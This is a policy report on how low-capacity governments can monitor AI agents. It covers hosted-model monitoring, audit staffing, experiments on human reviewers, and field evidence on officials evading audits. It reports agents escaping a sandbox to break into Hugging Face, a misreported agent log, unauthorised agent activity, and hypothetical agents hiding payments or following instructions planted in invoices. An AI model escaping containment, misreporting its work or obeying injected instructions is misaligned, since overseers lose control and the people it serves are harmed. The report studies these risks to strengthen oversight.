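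Much of an agent's log, including amounts, dates, account numbers and tool names, looks much the same in any language, so even a monitor with poor Amharic could detect that an agent paid one person twice. It would be less reliable at judging whether a doctor's letter in Amharic supported a claim. A ministry could measure the difference by planting the same errors in matching files in English and the local language. Where the monitor does much worse in the local language, the ministry should limit what the agent may do with those files instead of relying on the monitor.

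### What developers monitor on hosted models

A ministry that uses a hosted model may get some monitoring without setting it up. OpenAI says in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that it monitors for misalignment whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, and that this comes "with significant compute cost". Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes monitoring in most settings where the company deploys its frontier models, both internally and externally.

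Monitoring models could catch serious misbehaviour that a weak ministry would miss. OpenAI replayed the July attack on Hugging Face with its current monitors, and they alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox. In the real incident, the agents broke into Hugging Face more than 30 hours after that point. But OpenAI ran the replay itself, using an attack it already knew about and the monitoring it applies to its own agents.

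Customers get a reduced version of the system, in which OpenAI does not routinely pass their cases to its human reviewers. The system can pause the conversation, and business customers can have it send alerts to their own software. Such an alert is useful to a low-capacity operator only if someone has connected it to a screen or phone that staff check.

Coverage also depends on technical choices that a ministry might make without knowing their effect. The monitoring applies to models above OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity risk, which suggests that an agent running on a cheap model may not be monitored. It covers requests that use tools when they are sent through OpenAI's Responses programming interface, but not through its Chat Completions interface. A ministry should ask its supplier to confirm in writing which model and interface its agent uses.

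Privacy terms can reduce the monitoring further. OpenAI has agreed with some customers to keep none of their data after it answers a request. It applies these agreements to its monitoring too, which can leave the monitor with less of the agent's history to analyse. A harmful plan spread over many requests would then be harder to recognise. A government contract could ask for the same terms, or for a ban on the company's staff reading any records. Either would be a reasonable request from a tax or health ministry, but the ministry would then have to keep its own full log and arrange its own monitoring.

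Developers' records can also help long after an incident. By October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity by its agents, after a review that reportedly cost over $500,000 a day. One day of that review cost as much as running the GPT-6 Luna monitor for 27 years. No low-capacity operator could pay for such a review, which would also be impossible if nobody had kept the records.

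### The objection to foreign monitoring

Many governments would object to a foreign company reading their citizens' records and being able to pause their services. The NZ Herald reports that officials in some countries are already alarmed about depending on foreign companies and governments for computing power. Lehdonvirta, an Oxford researcher, compares countries that control computing power to oil producers. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, treats the concern as partly legal, because a state has more power to set rules for AI systems when the computers are on its territory.

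The objection is weaker for a ministry that already uses a hosted model, because the developer's computers must receive the text for the model to answer. Refusing the monitoring does not keep the records off those computers, though it may affect how long the company keeps them and whether its staff can read them. A government that can't accept this exposure should not give those records to the hosted model.

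The power to pause a service creates a separate problem, because a false alarm could stop an agent in the middle of a monthly benefit run and the ministry might have no one to call. A large customer could negotiate a named contact and a time limit for restoring the service, but a small state may have to accept the standard terms. It can reduce this risk by keeping enough staff and paper forms to make urgent payments without the agent.

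Domestic monitoring has political risks too. If the same ministry runs the agent, the monitor and the log, an official who wants to hide a mistake can switch off all three. A foreign developer has less reason to protect that official. For an agent that pays benefits, a government might therefore keep the developer's monitoring and send a copy of the log to its supreme audit institution. The institution could check the log with a small open-weight model from another company.

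## Surveys and experiments on human reviewers

A supreme audit institution can check an agent's log only if it has people to read what a monitor flags. Most of these institutions already report shortages of staff, skills or both. In experiments, people missed many of an agent's mistakes even when they knew they were supposed to check its work.

### How many reviewers there are

The broadest evidence comes from IDI's *Global SAI Stocktaking Report 2023* (2023), a survey of 166 supreme audit institutions by an international body that supports them. Only 37% considered their staff adequate in both numbers and skills, while 32% were short of people, 10% of skills, and 20% of both. The share reporting adequate staff was 11% in small island developing states and 47% elsewhere. More than 40% of institutions in high-income countries also reported a shortage.

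The institutions were assessing themselves on their ordinary audits, so one that was satisfied with its staff in 2023 may still have nobody who can interpret an AI agent's log. About a third had not assigned IT support to staff with suitable skills, and only 41% had a plan for improving digital skills.

Lack of money explains part of the shortage. Among institutions with enough funding, 60% had adequate staff, compared with 10% of those without enough. Only 49% fully control what they pay, so many can't raise salaries to keep a specialist. Most follow public-sector pay scales, which makes it harder to compete with private audit firms. Just 39% had practices to encourage staff to stay and to prepare successors. These figures describe policies and don't measure how many trained auditors leave. OECD's *Safeguarding the independence of supreme audit institutions* cites a 2021 World Bank index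 in which only 22 of 118 countries fully met the criteria for letting audit institutions manage their own staffing.

Evidence on cybersecurity staff is thinner. The clearest example comes from South Africa, which is not a low-income country. The Citizen's *‘Challenges around salaries’* reports that the auditor-general found a 54% vacancy rate in government technology posts and linked the vacancies to pay. It is unclear from the article whether the figure covers only the state IT agency or departments more widely.

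Reviewers also need protection from the offices they check. IDI found that 82% of audit institutions in high-income countries considered the law on their independence fully or mostly adequate, compared with 48% in low-income countries. Across all income groups, 44% said the government had interfered with their budgets, for example by cutting them or paying late.

Even when a review is good, the problems it finds may not be fixed. The United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) notes, from the same survey, that governments act to a limited extent or not at all on the performance audits of most audit institutions in the least developed countries and small island states.

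### How often people miss an agent's mistakes

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that the automatic checks caught in two, and had a fault that they missed in the other two. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

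Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Typing speed, mouse movement and heart rate did not distinguish people who caught the fault from those who missed it, but time spent on the task did. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though part of the extra time probably went to repairing the fault. An office could still use time as a rough warning sign, because a reviewer who clears a complicated case in seconds is unlikely to have checked it.

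Findings were similar for people who judged an agent's finished work without having to repair it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) showed 12 employees of a large technology company the results of an agent's web research, half of which were wrong. With the standard display, which listed the agent's steps and screenshots, participants judged 73% of results correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results.

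In an earlier part of the same research, one participant used an agent to order a pizza. The agent's log listed three items added to the basket, and the participant believed the log, although the basket contained only two. As the ROGUE-AI tests also showed, reviewers need more than an agent's own account of what it did.

In the earlier example of two operators, the strong operator's reviewers recognise 85% of wrong actions. If they recognised only 39%, the operator's undetected harms would rise from about 3 to 6.

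### Approving actions in advance

With approval prompts, the reviewer has to decide whether an action should happen at all. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

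| How the permissions worked | Share of prompts for excessive actions that people approved | Share of excessive actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The person decided on every action | 40% | 40% |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest | 46% | 46% |
| The person wrote rules in advance | 67% | 60% |

The model referred all 7 excessive actions to a person, but people still approved nearly half of them. Cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 was not enough to make people refuse more.

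The rules worked worst because people mostly put off deciding. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They therefore still had to make most decisions when the assistant was about to act. A ministry can avoid this by deciding in advance that, for example, an agent may never create a supplier.

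Yan's participants supervised an imaginary assistant with no real money at stake, and some may have approved travel insurance because they thought it was a good idea. An official checking a payment against written rules has less room for personal taste. Yan's participants also did much better than Anthropic's paid testers. Reviewers' performance evidently depends on the task, so a ministry can't assume its own reviewers would match the rate in either study.

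### What repetition does to reviewers

People may also stop paying close attention to what they approve as they get used to an agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls this approval fatigue and distinguishes it from automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether 400 programmers changed how they reviewed code written by AI agents as they did more reviews. The programmers submitted 11,429 reviews over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30% in the first half of each person's reviews to 37% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest.

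The agents may have written better code, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers had no direct measure of quality, but they found that the typical size of the agents' changes stayed the same and that approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell. These findings make general leniency an unlikely explanation, but they don't show whether reviewers were tired or had correctly learned to trust the agents.

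In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching cluttered images missed a far larger share of targets when targets were rare. Faults were common in the experiments on agents: a third of the programming tasks had a hidden fault, and half of the web research was wrong. But in the earlier example of a monitor with a 2% false-alarm rate, only 9 of 209 flags, or about 4%, were real. If rarity affects people reviewing records as it affects people searching images, an office's reviewers will miss a larger share of faults than reviewers did in these experiments.

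Seeing an obvious failure may help reviewers catch hidden faults, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught a hidden fault in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had just six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Showing people their results looks more promising. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their code had performed, and their success with hidden faults rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of the improvement. A ministry that plants errors to measure its reviewers could show them which ones they missed at almost no extra cost. Adding 20 planted errors to the 209 flags would also raise the share of flags with a real or planted fault from 4% to 13%, which might keep reviewers more alert.

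### How many reviews fit in a day

The time each review takes determines how many flags a small staff can handle. The National Audit Office of Tanzania covered 133 public bodies in its IT audit. If it could assign 20 auditors only to agents' flags, and each read them for five hours a day, it would have 100 hours of review time a day. The figure of 20 is illustrative, and few audit institutions could spare so many auditors.

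| Time per review | Where the time comes from | Reviews a day | Reviews a day for each body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | People approving every action in Yan's experiment | 45,000 | 338 |
| 4 minutes | People judging finished web research for Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 1,500 | 11 |
| 11 minutes | People who caught and fixed a hidden fault for Dissanayake and colleagues | 545 | 4 |

If each body had one agent that produced 209 flags a month, the auditors could review all of them at four minutes each, but fewer than half at 11 minutes each. They could easily review them all at eight seconds each, but people working at that speed approved 40% of the excessive actions.

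Most flags should therefore go to staff in the office that runs the agent, and the audit institution should check a sample of their decisions. This requires staff who can recognise a wrong action, who may not be the people who know most about AI.

### Why a clerk may beat a specialist

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who knew the programming language better fixed more of the hidden faults, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Beginners in the language fixed 17% of the faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the direction is what one would expect, because a person can't notice that a requirement is missing without understanding it.

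The same probably applies to office work. Suppose an agent approves a month's salary for 40 teachers at a village school. A foreign AI specialist might find nothing wrong, because the form is complete, the bank account is valid, and the total matches the number of teachers. But a district clerk may know that the school has only four classrooms, or that it closed after a flood.

The clerk would be less able to explain the error. The agent might have merged two schools with similar names or read a number from the wrong column, and the cause determines which other payments need checking. Someone who understands agents can trace the error through the log and search for similar cases. The office needs both kinds of knowledge, but less of the specialist's, since clerks could examine every flag they have time for and a specialist could investigate the few that they mark as wrong.

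A clerk who knows one district well may know nothing about the next, and some clerks have reasons not to report a wrong payment. No experiment described here tested government clerks. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on overseeing AI consists mostly of conceptual arguments and controlled studies of artificial tasks. A ministry could compare its clerks with an outside specialist by giving both the same 50 old payments, including 10 known errors.

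### Ways to stretch a small staff

Countries could share the specialists. AFROSAI-E, the association of audit institutions in English-speaking Africa, already trains some. Its *Spotlight on building IS audit capacity champions and experts programmes* describes a workshop in Pretoria in November 2024 where experienced IT auditors studied security testing. India's audit institution has announced a nine-month AI course open to auditors from other countries, according to Daily Excelsior's *INTOSAI adopts cybersecurity, remote audits work plan for 2026-28*.

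Trained specialists may not be available when another country needs them. IDI reports that the number of audit institutions that helped their peers fell from 71 in 2017–2019 to 42 in 2020–2022, and considers the pandemic a major reason. The members of a pool may also be short of capacity at the same time. AFROSAI-E's *2022 State of the Region ICBF Self-Assessment Report* (2023) notes a "continued downward trend" in the overall maturity of the association's members.

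Like the outsider in the village school example, a shared specialist lacks local knowledge. Regional pools therefore suit work that is much the same everywhere, such as tracing an agent's error through a log or testing a monitor, but they are a poor substitute for the clerks.

Reviewers can also concentrate on the actions that could do the most damage, which auditors call sampling by value at risk. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a month, and the largest 200 account for 60% of the money. Reading those 200 takes the same effort as reading 200 at random, which would cover about 2% of the money on average.

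The weakness is that nobody would check the small payments. A wrongly stopped disability benefit may be a tiny sum in the ministry's accounts but serious for the person who depends on it, and a wrong entry in a land register involves no payment at all.

The reviewer could instead read the 150 largest payments and a random 50 of the others. If the agent mishandled 5% of the others, there would be a 92% chance that the random 50 included at least one error. If the reviewer recognised only 39% of the errors they read, the chance of catching at least one would fall to 63%.

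Even this simple method requires an office to write down what it considers risky. IDI found that 41% of audit institutions had no documented risk assessment for choosing which public bodies to audit for compliance with the rules.

AI can help reviewers find the relevant part of a long record. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that listed each task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met them, and linked each one to the evidence. People took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong result with this display, compared with 271 seconds with the standard one.

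But they still accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results, and their average confidence in those mistaken judgements rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. One possible reason is that the marks came from the agent's own reasoning. If that reasoning wrongly counted a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a green tick beside the requirement.

It might be safer for the AI to show the reviewer the original documents and the relevant rule, and to give its own verdict only after the reviewer has recorded theirs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Delaying the AI's verdict would not help if the AI left out the document that mattered, so reviewers would still need to open some complete records themselves.

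Reviewers might not use the reasoning an agent shows them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, several interviewees skipped their agents' displayed reasoning because there was too much of it or it took too long to read. A small office may find one page showing the payment, the rule and the supporting document more useful than a full account of what the agent considered.

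## Field experiments on whether officials accept monitoring

Many logs go unread because offices lack staff, but some may go unread because officials would rather not know what they contain. State audits seldom distinguish between the two. The Tanzanian count of unreviewed security logs, for example, would not show whether an office had an overworked technician or a reluctant director. The difference matters to anyone funding a fix, because money and training may achieve little where officials don't want to monitor their agents.

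Economists have studied the same problem in people through several field experiments, none of which involved AI. They introduced monitoring in randomly chosen places and compared the results with those in places without it.

### Audits that reduced theft

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a road with public money. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of such projects. Officials in 283 randomly chosen villages learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come.

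To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour had cost, and compared this with what each village said it had spent. Making an audit certain reduced missing spending from roughly 28% to 20%.

A lot of money still went missing, partly because the auditors rarely found proof of theft. They reported a problem in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were procedural faults, such as missing receipts. Prosecutions of village officials were also rare. The audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years, and Olken estimates that missing spending would fall to about 6% there. Some officials may also have switched to favours that the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road.

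Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. Invitations raised attendance at the meetings where officials accounted for the money by about 40%, but had little effect on total missing spending. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, bypassing the village government. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that villagers' participation reduced missing spending, but only where no audit was planned. If the public relies on auditors in the same way with AI agents, adding an outside audit may reduce the number of complaints. The share of harms that outsiders notice would then rise by less than the auditors' findings suggest.

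From 2003, Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and sent teams of 10 to 15 auditors to check how they had spent federal money. The lotteries had selected 1,949 municipalities by February 2015. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time, and found that corruption was about 8% lower in the previously audited group.

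This effect is smaller than in Indonesia, where the drop was 8 percentage points. Avis and colleagues estimate that Brazilian municipalities diverted about 30% of the money audited, so an 8% reduction is only about 2.4 points. But the Indonesian study measured the effect of knowing an audit was coming. In Brazil, both groups had the same chance of another audit, so that study measured the remaining effect of a past one.

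Fear of legal action seems to explain most of the Brazilian result. An audit raised the chance of later legal action by 20%, and in a statistical model, the threat of such action accounted for 72% of the fall in corruption. The audits did not reduce mismanagement, meaning irregularities without corruption. *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* (Ferrali and Kim) studied the municipalities' bureaucrats rather than their mayors, and found a short-run improvement only in managerial practices in highly corrupt places. Audits may therefore do more to deter officials from misusing an AI agent than to prevent careless mistakes in setting one up.

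An audit office can gain some of the benefit without visiting everyone. Avis and colleagues describe another Brazilian experiment, in which auditors told 120 municipalities in May 2009 that they would audit 30 of them a year later. The share of local purchases that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20%. A supreme audit institution could similarly tell every office with an AI agent that it will inspect the logs of a quarter of them, chosen by lottery.

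### Attendance checks that officials undermined

Central government auditors did the checking in Indonesia and Brazil. Two Indian experiments relied on the monitored workers' own superiors to enforce the rules, and the results were worse.

*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) reports an experiment run with a charity, Seva Mandir, and the health administration of Udaipur, a district in Rajasthan. At 33 randomly chosen health posts, the nurse had to stamp a register three times every Monday, using a locked machine that printed the date and time. Another 39 posts had no machine. A nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay, and one who did so for a second month would face suspension.

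Researchers made surprise visits to check attendance. From May to October 2006, nurses were present on 59% of monitored days, compared with 30% at the other posts. From November to June, the figure was 43% for both groups.

This decline appeared in the official records as more "exempt days", on which the local health centre had excused the nurse for work elsewhere, and more days with a broken machine, rather than as absence. Some machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. Officials refused the researchers' request for the health centres' lists of exempt days.

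Lack of capacity can't explain this failure, because the charity had supplied the machines and collected the data. Banerjee and colleagues think the health officials gave in to pressure from the nurses, while few patients cared enough about the posts to push the other way. Granting exemptions was less embarrassing than cancelling the scheme. It also left the district head with no grounds to discipline anyone, since on paper everyone was following the rules.

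An AI agent's log could fill up with "approved exceptions" and "technical faults" in the same way. If officials at the strong operator in the earlier example switched off the log for half of the agent's actions, undetected harms would rise from about 3 to 6, and further if they chose the half with more of the harmful actions. An audit institution should therefore count exceptions and outages separately, and check a few of them against other evidence.

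The same charity had more success with teachers. *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural India*, from the research organisation IPA, describes a study of 113 informal schools in the same district, where cameras recorded attendance and teachers' pay depended on it. Absence fell, and pupils received about 30% more days of instruction. Seva Mandir ran those schools itself, so it could apply its own pay rules without going through the health administration. Teachers and nurses differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the charity's control over pay mattered more than the monitoring equipment.

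In Karnataka, the state government designed the monitoring itself. *Deal with the Devil* (Dhaliwal and Hanna, 2014) reports that the government gave fingerprint readers to 140 randomly chosen health centres out of 322. Staff scanned a thumb when they arrived and left, and each centre sent the data to the state capital every day. Attendance rose by 14.7% overall but did not change measurably among doctors, who had been present only 36% of the time before the scheme.

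The state had planned to deduct unauthorised absences from each employee's leave. Local health officers approved nearly every exemption staff asked for and never made a serious effort to deduct the leave. The procedure was hard to use even for a willing officer, because it required a notice to the employee, a reply, a presentation to a director in the state capital, and then a request to a separate accounting office.

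Officials also feared that doctors would leave for better-paid private work. Their concern about staffing had some basis, because the monitored centres found it harder to attract nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians. Low capacity can therefore contribute to officials' reluctance to monitor. A ministry whose only technician also runs its AI agent may choose not to question the technician's logs for fear of losing them.

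Even without penalties, monitoring reduced the share of babies born weighing less than 2.5 kilograms by 26% in the areas around the monitored centres. But women there were less likely to know that they could claim state payments for giving birth in a health facility, and Dhaliwal and Hanna suspect that some staff made up for the extra monitoring by taking money in other ways.

Rich governments grant exemptions too. In the blog post *USA*, Vota (2026) reports that 227 of the AI systems on the American government's public list could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies received extra time to comply for 206 of these because they could not certify that the required safeguards were in place. Vota calls this a 91% non-compliance rate, although agencies with a permitted extension were not breaking the rules. The count can't show whether agencies were unable or unwilling to comply. But an extension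 that keeps being renewed would have the same effect as the nurses' exempt days.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, large polluters must hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them. Under this system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit.

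The two-year experiment covered 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate agency repeated a random 20% of these auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from hiring better people. But the experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from ending the factories' power to choose and pay their auditors.

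A ministry that hires a company to test its agent or review the agent's actions creates the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's factories did when they hired their own auditors. An audit institution could instead assign the company from an approved list and pay it from a common fund. Having a second reviewer repeat a fifth of the work would also be manageable. If an agent produces 209 flags a month, the reviewer would re-examine about 42.

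Governments have adopted random assignment of auditors for industry. Gujarat's regulator began to require it in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research centre J-PAL. India's 2025 national rules also assign environmental auditors at random, as Vision IAS reports in *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). But a ministry may not accept the same reform for itself, because it may gain much less from an honest report about its own agent than a regulator gains from one about a factory.

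### What an agent's log reveals about people

A useful log has to show why an agent acted, so it must also include what people told the agent to do. Suppose an official wants to pay a friend's company for goods that never arrived. The official can ask a clerk in person and leave no record, but if the official asks an AI agent, the log will include the instruction, the time and the official's user account.

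| Log entry | What it can show about a person |
|---|---|
| Instructions | An official asked for a payment without a delivery note |
| Permissions | A manager gave the agent access it did not need |
| Approvals | A reviewer approved 200 payments in ten minutes |
| Alerts | Staff knew about a fault for weeks |
| Interruptions | Someone switched off the log on the day of a large transfer |

Even an honest official may dislike such a record, since it also shows ordinary mistakes and slow work. The official might then ask for a log that records the agent's actions but not its instructions.

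People with more to hide could delete the log, as those behind Malawi's Cashgate fraud did with payment records. They may also object to permission limits, because a limit that stops an agent from adding a fake supplier by mistake also stops it from adding one on an official's orders.

This mechanism is inferred from how people respond to audits. No experiment has compared offices whose agents keep full logs with offices whose agents do not. If the inference is right, officials will resist logging most strongly where they use the agent for something improper, so improper uses will be overrepresented in the missing logs.

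### Mexico's transparency authority

A government that must keep records can still make them harder to obtain. Until March 2025, Mexicans who were refused public information could appeal to INAI, an institute independent of the government. Transparencia para el Pueblo ("Transparency for the People"), a unit of the federal anti-corruption ministry, now handles appeals against the federal executive, while Congress and other bodies handle appeals against themselves. In Periódico Mirador's *A un año de la desaparición del INAI y el vacío generado* (2026), former INAI commissioner Julieta del Río objects that the government is now both judge and party in these appeals.

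Appeals against the federal executive fell from 15,163 in INAI's last full year to 5,991 in the new unit's first, according to El Universal's *Bajan 60% las quejas por negar datos de la Federación*. Del Río and another former commissioner told the newspaper that people had become discouraged, though both have reason to defend the old system. The new unit ordered a change to the original answer in 49% of appeals, and agencies corrected their own answers in another 25%.

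Bodies that judge appeals against themselves may rule for the citizen less often. Vanguardia's *Sin INAI, el Congreso batea a los ciudadanos* (2026) reports that the internal controllers of Mexico's two houses of Congress resolved 125 appeals and overturned no answers in a citizen's favour. Excélsior's *INE se estanca en la opacidad; alega secrecía; ven retroceso en transparencia* reports that the national electoral institute refused 179 requests as confidential between April and December 2025, twice as many as in the same months of 2024, although it received fewer requests.

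The government gives other reasons for the change. It says the new unit runs on 52% of INAI's budget (Canchola 2026, *Anticorrupción presume ahorros con nuevo organismo de transparencia*), and President Claudia Sheinbaum has accused INAI of corruption (Martínez 2026, *INAI no era la mejor institución*). In August 2026 Sheinbaum announced a decree meant to limit officials' discretion to withhold information and to open more contracts to the public (Expansión Política 2026, *Sheinbaum firma decreto de transparencia*). A government that only wanted secrecy would have little reason to issue such a decree, although the decree's effect depends on who hears the appeals.

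Mexico's social security institute answered 27.5% of the 36,940 information requests it received in 2025 by saying the information did not exist, according to Excélsior's *Autónomos asfixian la transparencia; impera opacidad administrativa*. Poor record keeping, or requests for files the institute never held, seem more likely explanations than concealment, because people mostly ask for their own medical files and pension contributions, which officials have little political reason to hide. Only 2.4% of people complained about the institute's answers, so complaints would be an unreliable way to discover that an AI agent had lost someone's pension record.

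The Mexican case shows that a state can weaken outside review while it still has the money and skilled staff to provide it. Vota points out that Mexico was expanding digital government at the same time as it closed INAI. A ministry there that used an AI agent to handle benefits could keep a perfect log and still refuse to show a claimant the relevant entries. This one case can't show how often governments avoid records, or prove why Mexico's government closed INAI.

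### Reasons to want an audit trail

Some officials want more monitoring, especially of people below them. A president who doubts that district offices report honestly can use an agent's log to check them, and Albania gave an AI system responsibility for procurement partly as a defence against bribery. In the experiments, too, higher levels of government monitored those below them. Brazil's federal government audited mayors, and Karnataka's state government tried to monitor rural health staff. Rulers may therefore accept detailed logs for an agent in a district office but resist them for one in a minister's own office.

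Lenders want monitoring for a different reason, which is to know where their money went. A World Bank loan paid for the Indonesian road programme, and the auditors' findings went to the Bank as well as to the programme's managers. The programme also paid each village in three instalments, and officials had to explain their spending at an open meeting before they received the second and third.

A lender could pay for an AI project in the same way. It might withhold the last fifth of the money until an auditor had planted errors in a copy of the agent's records and measured how many the office caught. That would be a better condition than requiring a log, because Udaipur's health posts had high absence despite a complete register.

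Even a corrupt leader has a reason to want records of what an AI agent does. A leader may know which clerks are loyal and how to threaten the others, but can't rely on loyalty or threats to control an AI agent. If the agent might pursue aims of its own, or obey instructions from a rival or a foreign supplier, a leader who can't check it risks losing control of payments or files.

Such a leader would probably prefer a private log. In the earlier formula, a private log could improve internal detection (D) while the share noticed by outsiders (e) stayed low or fell. It might catch a misaligned agent but would do little to help a citizen whom the agent had harmed on the leader's orders. There is no field evidence on how leaders would weigh these considerations.

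### How far the findings apply to AI

These results are more relevant to officials who might misuse an AI agent or ignore its errors than to the agent itself. Olken's 8 percentage points measure how officials respond to the prospect of shame or lost office, so a ministry can't use the figure to predict how much an audit would reduce its agent's misbehaviour.

The Gujarat experiment probably applies most directly, because people would still choose, pay and check the auditors. An auditor who wants another contract has the same reason to give a favourable report whether the client runs a dye factory or an AI benefits agent. But harm from an agent may be harder to measure than pollution, so repeat audits might reveal honest disagreement as well as false reporting.

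Monitoring an AI agent should be easier than monitoring staff in one respect, because an agent will not complain to the district health officer, break a monitoring machine or leave for a private hospital. Karnataka's officials tolerated absence partly to keep their doctors, a reason that does not apply to software. But other people whom the log exposes may oppose monitoring, including the supplier, the manager who chose the agent and the reviewers who approved its work.

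People can also avoid an agent's log by doing their work elsewhere. In Indonesia, jobs for relatives increased when auditors began to check the accounts. An official who knows that the ministry's agent records every instruction could prepare a false invoice with a chatbot on a personal phone, then upload it as an ordinary document. The log would show only that the agent paid an invoice that looked valid.

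The experiments may also make officials look more willing than they are, because researchers can usually run them only where a government agrees. In Karnataka, six health centres refused to take part in any surveys or pilot projects, so the researchers left them out. All the experiments took place in countries with working audit agencies or research partners, and a state with neither may respond differently.

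A funder could learn more about a particular ministry by offering to pay for a complete log, a trained reviewer and a daily copy of the log held at the supreme audit institution. If the ministry accepts all three and the log still goes unread, the problem is probably capacity. If it accepts the log and the reviewer but refuses to send the copy, more money is unlikely to help.

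## Case reports on telling an agent's fault from a person's

When money goes missing from an office that runs an AI agent, the officials who resisted monitoring may be among the suspects. An agent's mistake and a clerk's theft can leave the same entry in a payment system. The office has to know which happened before deciding whether to repair the agent or investigate its staff, because a wrong answer leaves the real cause unaddressed.

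### Five explanations for one payment

Suppose a pension ministry finds that its agent's account has paid $40,000 to a company nobody recognises.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has aims of its own | It hid the payment, or made others like it when nothing in the task prompted them | A mistake that the agent left out of its summary |
| The agent made a mistake | The company's name resembles a real supplier's, and the agent repeats the payment when it gets the same documents | A fraudster who chose a similar name on purpose |
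| Someone gave the agent a bad instruction | The log contains the instruction and the user's name | An instruction sent from a stolen user account |
| An insider used the agent's account | The payment matches no task in the agent's log, and the sign-in came from an office computer | An attacker who had taken over that computer |
| An outsider broke in | Malware, a sign-in from an unknown network, or an invoice with hidden instructions | An insider who let the attacker in |

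Several of these can be true at once. For example, a clerk might hide an instruction in an invoice, and the agent might follow it.

Where the money went is often useful evidence. An agent that misreads an invoice will usually pay a real supplier, who may well return the money. A newly opened bank account that someone empties within days suggests a human thief, as it did in Malawi's Cashgate fraud, but it doesn't show whether the thief works in the office. This evidence is missing when the agent's account has deleted a file, because it's possible that nobody gained anything.

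### How much the account name proves

Before looking at the details, an investigator might think an insider 20 times as likely as the agent to have made the payment. This figure is illustrative, but staff were stealing from governments long before there were AI agents. The investigator then learns that the payment came from the agent's account. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities, gives the new odds:

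new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the agent did it ÷ chance of the evidence if an insider did it)

The odds that the agent did it start at 1:20. When staff share the account, the evidence might be only twice as likely if the agent did it than if a person did. That raises the odds to 2:20, a 9% chance. When only the agent can use the account, the evidence might be 100 times as likely, which raises the odds to 100:20, an 83% chance.

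| How many times as likely the evidence is if the agent did it | Chance that the agent did it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 100 | 83% |
| 380 | 95% |

Few offices could justify a ratio of 100, which requires that at most one insider theft in 100 would leave the same evidence. If three technicians know the agent's password, perhaps one insider theft in ten would leave it, which limits the ratio to 10. The office therefore determines much of the strength of its evidence when it decides who can use the agent's account or reset its password, long before any money goes missing.

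The starting odds also depend on the office. Where an agent makes nearly all the payments, an insider might be only 5 times as likely as the agent to be at fault. With the same evidence, the probability that the agent was at fault would then be 29% for the shared account and 95% for the private one.

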